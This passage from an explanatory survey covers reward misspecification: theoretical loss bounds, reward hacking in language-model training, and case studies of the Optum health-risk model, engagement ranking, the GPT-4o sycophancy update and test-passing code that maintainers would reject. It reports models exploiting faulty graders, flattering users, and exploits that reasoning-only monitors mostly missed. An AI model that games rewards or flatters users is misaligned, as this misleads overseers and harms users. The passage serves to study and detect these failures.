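The loss is limited here because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and that some omitted attribute can fall very low. Diminishing returns can have this effect. Suppose two attributes share a fixed budget, and an amount s of either contributes 1 − e^(−s) to utility. If both start at zero, moving five units from the first to the second gains 0.99 utility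 from the second and loses about 147 from the first.

These assumptions don't always hold. An omitted attribute that doesn't compete with the others may not get worse, and a robot that stops early may never reach the harmful part of the path. The result is a good reason to worry about omissions when a powerful optimiser controls resources people need for other things, but it gives little reason to reject every incomplete reward.

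Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a remedy that empiricists should like. In each round, the designer gives the robot a new proxy made of two attributes: the one that would gain the most utility per unit of resources and the one that would gain the least. The robot holds all other attributes constant. At the start of the example, the two are revenue and well-being. The squares of their values total 50, so the best split is 5 each, which brings utility to its maximum of 20 in one round. But the designer has to know how much every attribute matters at each stage, including those she left out because they were hard to measure. The robot must also be able to keep the attributes outside the proxy unchanged.

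### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A proxy often works well for ordinary behaviour and fails only when training moves far away from it. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a bound. They start with a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving, and measure the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the steps that policy takes. For any new policy that never does anything the base policy never does,

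true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visitation vector has moved from the base policy's, with each vector scaled to sum to 1. It grows quickly when the agent more often does things the base policy rarely did. A step that rises from 0.1% to 10% of the total contributes about 10.

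Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. If the proxy gain rises to 1 but χ² rises to 4, the bound is −0.25, so the designer can no longer be sure that the new policy is an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on this bound. These are the median true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
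|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Training on the proxy alone was much worse than not training at all. With the penalty, the agents improved on the base policy in every task. They achieved about 85% of the gain available from the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These results somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because the researchers report the best penalty strength for each task, and a designer without the true reward would have to estimate it.

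How the designer measures distance from the base policy matters too. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the model's choice of output. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is equivalent to the measure used in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. In longer tasks, though, small changes can accumulate. An insulin controller that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give a bound like theirs.

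### The loss when no reward fits

That bound assumes the true objective is a Markov reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* left open how much a designer can lose by approximating an objective that isn't one.

If the value of every policy under some reward, plus a constant, is within δ of its value under the objective, then the policy that maximises the reward is at most 2δ worse than the best policy. This is because the reward-based value can be δ too high for the chosen policy and δ too low for the best one. In the earlier example of maximising the worse of two scores, either action alone is worth 0 and a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5. The closest reward gives every policy a value of 0.25, so δ is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5, which matches the total loss found earlier.

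More recent results cover a narrower problem, in which a true reward exists but lies outside the class of rewards or values that the system can learn. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) splits the loss into a part due to limited data and a part due to this misfit, and proves that neither is avoidable in the worst case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives an upper bound on total loss with an extra term proportional to the number of episodes times the square of the misfit. Halving the misfit reduces that term by three-quarters, while training for longer increases it. Neither result covers goals like the worse of two scores, which aren't expected sums of any reward.

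A close proxy can be enough, but it has to be close to the intended objective for every policy that training might reach. Correlation between the two on familiar behaviour guarantees closeness only while the agent stays near that behaviour.

### Rising reward and falling scores

If a designer can't establish this in advance, the training reward won't show the problem during a trial run either. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions from HealthBench, with a small language model applying the rubrics. The training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell.

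Part of the cause was that the judge gave credit for things the response didn't contain. In one case, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only mentioned that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted whatever had satisfied it. One judge still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the other in 69.8%. They used responses from training, but a designer could find this fault without a trial run by running the same test on an untrained model's responses.

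*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes another run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The independent evaluation also has to be large enough. Verma reports a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the comparison used 500. At around 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500.

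Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain how reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. They consider a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those are wrong, then the model is right p(1 − q) of the time. Suppose p rises from 50% to 70% during training while q rises from 20% to 50%. The reward rises by 20 percentage points, but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 35%.

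They also prove that no amount of data from the same grader can reveal this. A grader that accepts only correct answers and one that also accepts some wrong ones can produce identical records of prompts, responses and verdicts, so a program that sees only those records will flag a problem equally often in both cases. A reviewer may recognise a wrong answer, but only by using knowledge that didn't come from the grader.

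The remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. If 5% of them are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. When Moya and colleagues used audits to correct a language model's training, correctness rose instead of falling. The audits have to examine the answers themselves, because a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), a monitor that read only the reasoning flagged 18% of the responses that exploited a wrong reward.

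### Whether a short trial predicts a long run

Even with a good independent measure, a trial may end too soon to show the gap. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a grader by adding a second judge that gave a bonus to any response with a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings and recorded when it began to exploit the bonus.

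The model began exploiting the bonus in six of the eight settings, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A 100-step trial would have exposed two of the eight faults, and a 200-step trial would have exposed three. The model never exploited the bonus in the other two settings, though Wang and colleagues suspect it might have with more training.

On both datasets, exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. In those cases, training the model to give good answers also reinforced the feature. A short trial is therefore more likely to reveal faults that resemble good work than faults that have little to do with the task.

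A larger model may also exploit a reward that seemed safe in a trial with a small model, as in the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes that in this and other work, the true reward sometimes rises with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapses. Some evidence points to more gradual change. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large preference model as the true objective and smaller ones as the training reward. The true score followed smooth curves whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the smaller model. A designer might extrapolate from such curves, but they don't rule out a sudden change when a more capable agent discovers a new strategy.

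An agent can also improve in a simulator while getting worse in reality, even if the reward is exactly right. This follows from a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a counterpart of the one about rewards. If policies may change over time, any two models of an environment that rank policies differently must rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

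### Poor optimisation or a wrong reward

When a trial does produce bad behaviour, the designer still has to find the cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a classroom example in which an agent moves on a five-by-five grid. The agent receives 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away, normally −10 for falling into a pit four steps away, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for any other step. With γ at 0.95, the route to the goal has a discounted return of 6.38.

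If a student changes the pit's reward to +5, the trained agent goes to the pit in all ten runs. It does the same if she changes the reward to +20. The behaviour looks identical, but the causes differ:

| Pit reward | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best policy | Cause of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | Too little exploration |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to the pit | Wrong reward |

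Jueng found the best policies by *value iteration*, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly updates it from the rewards and the values of neighbouring states until the numbers settle. The pit becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds R, where

0.95³R − 0.285 = 6.38

so R is about 7.77. Below this threshold, the agent falls into the pit because it is closer and ends the episode before the agent can discover the goal. More exploration should help. Above it, better training only makes the agent more reliable at reaching the pit.

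However, although the +5 reward makes the right policy optimal, it ranks falling into the pit above wandering around safely, so an agent that stops short of the optimum can easily end up in the pit. An expressibility check would miss this flaw if it examined only the best policy and not how the reward ranks the others.

Value iteration is impractical for large systems, but a designer can often run a simpler test by comparing the return of an example of the behaviour she wanted with the return of what the agent did. If the agent's bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the desired behaviour scores higher, the agent has failed to find a behaviour that earns more reward, although some other bad behaviour might score higher still.

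Designers who skip this step tend to adjust the reward until the agent behaves as they want, as happened in every paper in the driving survey that described how its reward was designed. Serena Booth and colleagues studied this practice in 2023 by running computational experiments and observing experts design rewards. They found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, making it work less well with another. Experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, whereas the algorithm maximises total reward, so some wrote rewards for the wrong task.

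Repeated trials also make the evaluation less independent. A designer who tries twenty rewards and keeps the one with the best score has optimised that score too, so she needs fresh data to evaluate the reward she kept. Each failed trial also rules out only one reward. In the two-state task, where no values for the four rewards work, she could keep adjusting them indefinitely without being able to tell from the results whether the task was impossible or she hadn't yet tried the right reward.

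## Cases in which a proxy replaced the goal unnoticed

A proxy can replace the goal unnoticed for years if everyone judges the system by the proxy. This happened with software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Similar replacements occurred in social media feeds, in an update to ChatGPT and in the tests developers use to grade coding agents. These cases are useful evidence because people later measured the goal, or at least saw how the system had affected it.

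### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are limited, so a model scores patients to find those with the greatest needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these models, at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. By industry estimates, models of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

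The model's developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs over the next year. Sicker patients cost more on average, but patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients.

By the usual standard, the model was accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping healthier White patients above it for sicker Black patients below it until both groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

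An elicitability test would have found nothing wrong, because expected cost is a quantity that an ordinary loss can express. The developers had picked the wrong quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels (the outcomes that a model learns to predict) and examined the patients each one placed in the top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
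|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A proxy can therefore be close to the goal on average and still fail one group badly, so it is risky to accept a proxy because of its overall correlation with the goal.

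The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The use of cost was publicly known. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten such models by how well they predicted it, and researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. One hospital group, Partners HealthCare, had even seen a symptom of the problem. According to The Washington Post (2019), it mapped its highest-scoring patients, found them concentrated in some of Boston's richest suburbs and decided to use the tool only alongside other information.

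Doctors' judgment didn't make up for the faulty label either. At the hospital in the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the model, disputed that it had failed. In Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019), the company replies that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems also use other data to select patients. New York's regulators told the company to show that the product didn't discriminate or to stop using it. If the goal was to predict cost, the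 signal expressed it perfectly, so the mismatch appears only when someone compares the signal with what hospitals used the scores for.

### What followed the health-risk study

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) makes comparing a model's ideal and actual targets a routine check. For every model an organisation uses, someone writes down the ideal target, the actual target and the risk that the difference will harm some group. One example is a scheduling model that predicts all missed appointments, including those missed for lack of transport, when the clinic wants to predict only those missed by choice. According to the playbook, no basic automated check can reveal a wrong target, so a person has to state the right one.

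*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) has since automated part of the work. Its method, AEquity, takes the patients that a label marks as high-risk and estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn to compress and reconstruct the records of each racial group. A large difference suggests that the label selects different kinds of patient from each group. With 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the estimates did not differ significantly.

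This can check a label before full-scale training, but someone has to propose the alternative labels and decide which groups to compare. A label that was wrong in the same way for both groups would pass. Gulamali and colleagues also tested this use of the method on a case where they already knew which label was biased.

Even a perfect measure of need might be the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the counterexample of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who has high future costs but whom a care manager can do little to help. They studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others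 switched to ranking by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months.

The study wasn't randomised, and Waymark, the company that provided the care, employed some of the researchers. But the result suggests that hospitals' stated goal was itself a proxy for the programme's benefit to each patient, which is harder to use in training. No patient's record contains that benefit, because each patient either receives the extra care or doesn't. A designer has to estimate it by comparing similar patients, much as learning a variance can require two outcomes for the same input.

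According to the American College of Radiology, a 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, and organisations had to comply by May 2025. The college adds that it has become less clear how the government plans to enforce the rule.

### Engagement in place of what users value

Social media companies earn most of their revenue from advertising. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that this requires content that keeps people on the platform and engaging with ads. Ranking algorithms therefore typically optimise for clicks, shares and likes. These may not reflect what users value, which outsiders can investigate by asking users.

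*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with a reverse-chronological feed in a preregistered analysis. Pandey and Milli's summary describes the study as a randomised controlled experiment. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets it selected.

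That last finding covers only political tweets, so it doesn't show that engagement is a poor guide to everything people read. The audit also tested only one company's ranking, so another way of weighting clicks, likes and shares might match users' preferences.

Probably none would match them exactly. Suppose a user replies to one post to thank its author and to another because it infuriated her. If the log records only that she replied, any signal computed from the log must score the two posts equally. The cleaning robot's photographs had the same flaw. A platform can widen its signal class by analysing the text of replies or by asking users what they want to see.

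When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the change reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, where people see mostly views they already hold. A designer who cares about public debate as well as satisfied users would therefore need more than a survey that asks users about individual tweets.

People widely discussed the possible harm from engagement ranking before this audit, and the practice continued after the audit measured it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a newer study of the same platform, now called X, which also found that its algorithm promotes content that provokes anger. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that X still optimises its feed for engagement. Engagement may be close to the real goal of a company that depends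 on advertising, in which case it is a proxy only from the user's point of view.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

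OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

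A new signal can have this effect if it carries enough weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the new signal, user ratings, scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.69. If they carry 50%, the frank answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. The ranking reverses when the weight on ratings passes 40%.

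In this example, some weighted sums score the frank answer higher, but the designer has chosen one that doesn't. OpenAI's account fits this, since the previous model was trained on a similar mixture of signals and was less sycophantic. User ratings alone might not have been enough to express the goal, because a rating given straight after an answer can't depend on whether the advice turns out well a month later. On OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

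OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

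This case suggests that trials may not expose a bad proxy. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, as did the new reward signal, so the test was likely to miss the same problems. A better check would have been to write pairs of frank and flattering answers, score them with the combined reward and see which scored higher. Knox and colleagues applied this preference check to driving rewards, and it requires no training.

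Wide release revealed the problem quickly. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. By then the update had reached a very large audience, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The company published no measurement of the harm. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

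### Passing tests in place of acceptable code

Developers often grade coding agents by running tests on the agents' code. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, an agent solves a problem if its code passes the associated tests. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their results on this benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Beyond passing tests, the people who maintain these projects want code they would add to the project.

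For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents and 47 human contributions that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human contributions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%.

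Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI contributions that passed the tests. The average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated grader. Valid solutions seldom failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed failed contributions covering 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that passed:

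- It didn't properly fix the problem.
- It broke something else in the project.
- It was badly written or ignored the project's standards.

The first two are usually failures to measure something that tests can express, and more thorough tests could run the cases the original ones missed. Tests that only check outputs can't express a preference for clear code, so the third needs a grader that reads the code, such as a human reviewer, a style checker or a language model with a rubric.

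METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and newer models may do better. Because the study examined a benchmark rather than a training run, it shows that the tests are an incomplete proxy but not how much training on them would widen the gap.

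The 68% figure also complicates any check of whether a training signal can express the objective. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human code that their projects had accepted, so "code a maintainer would accept" isn't a precise objective. They agreed more about whether a contribution was nearly ready, rating about 85% of the human ones as at least 80% of the way to being ready. A designer could use that looser standard, and the AI contributions still scored about half as well on it as on the tests.

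OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that contributors wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. As a result, the tests are incomplete, and some are also too strict. METR had noticed the gap between passing the tests and being good code earlier, in a smaller study where its staff reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. A designer could detect this gap before training by having maintainers review a small sample of passing code, or by making a good solution needlessly convoluted and checking whether its score falls.

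### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could the signal class express the goal? | Was there a checkable statement of the goal? | Check that could have caught the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk model | Largely, because the same records contained better labels | Hospitals wanted to find need, but developers tested accuracy on cost | Compare the ideal target with the actual one, then compare equally sick patients |
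| Social media ranking | Probably not from engagement alone, but better with survey answers | Users could supply one by rating posts | Measure how well the engagement ranking agrees with users' own |
| GPT-4o update | Probably, with different weights on the reward signals | In prose, but with no test required for release | Score pairs of frank and flattering answers with the combined reward |
| Test-passing code | Partly, since tests can cover what code does but not how readable it is | Only in part, because maintainers' standards vary | Have maintainers review a sample of passing code |

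The health-risk model and GPT-4o are mainly cases of omission. Designers had something better available and didn't use it or didn't test for it. The other two cases involve real limits on what a signal can express, but only within a narrow class of signals. Engagement logs and output tests both discard information that the goal depends on, and the remedy is to collect more evidence. None of the four cases shows a goal that every practical signal would fail to express, and none came from the mathematical limits of Markov reward.

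Other documented failures also need different kinds of fixes. Changing the weights in the CARLA driving reward would stop it from scoring a crash above staying parked, while graders that reward guessing need a new scoring rule. The faulty translation of temporal logic is the clearest example of a reward that couldn't express its goal, and researchers found it by analysing the method rather than by observing harm in use.

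These cases therefore support people who recommend simple checks more than those who expect inexpressible goals to be a common cause of failure. They also partly support the sceptics, because each check depends on someone stating what the signal should measure. In the health-risk case, the relevant facts had been public for twenty years before anyone compared them with the label.

These cases can't show how common inexpressibility is, because researchers can document only the replacements they discover. To discover one, they usually need a measure of the goal that is separate from the training signal. Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records, Milli and colleagues had survey answers, and METR had maintainers' judgments. Where such a measure exists, a designer can often train on it or on something close to it, so the goal was probably expressible in some wider class. Goals that nobody knows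 how to measure are harder to express and less likely to appear among the documented cases.

Access to information also affects which cases become known. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the model's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely have that access. Most of what is known about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's own published account. If a chatbot gradually made its users worse at judging advice over ten years, their ratings might stay high, and neither the company nor its users would have an obvious reason to investigate.
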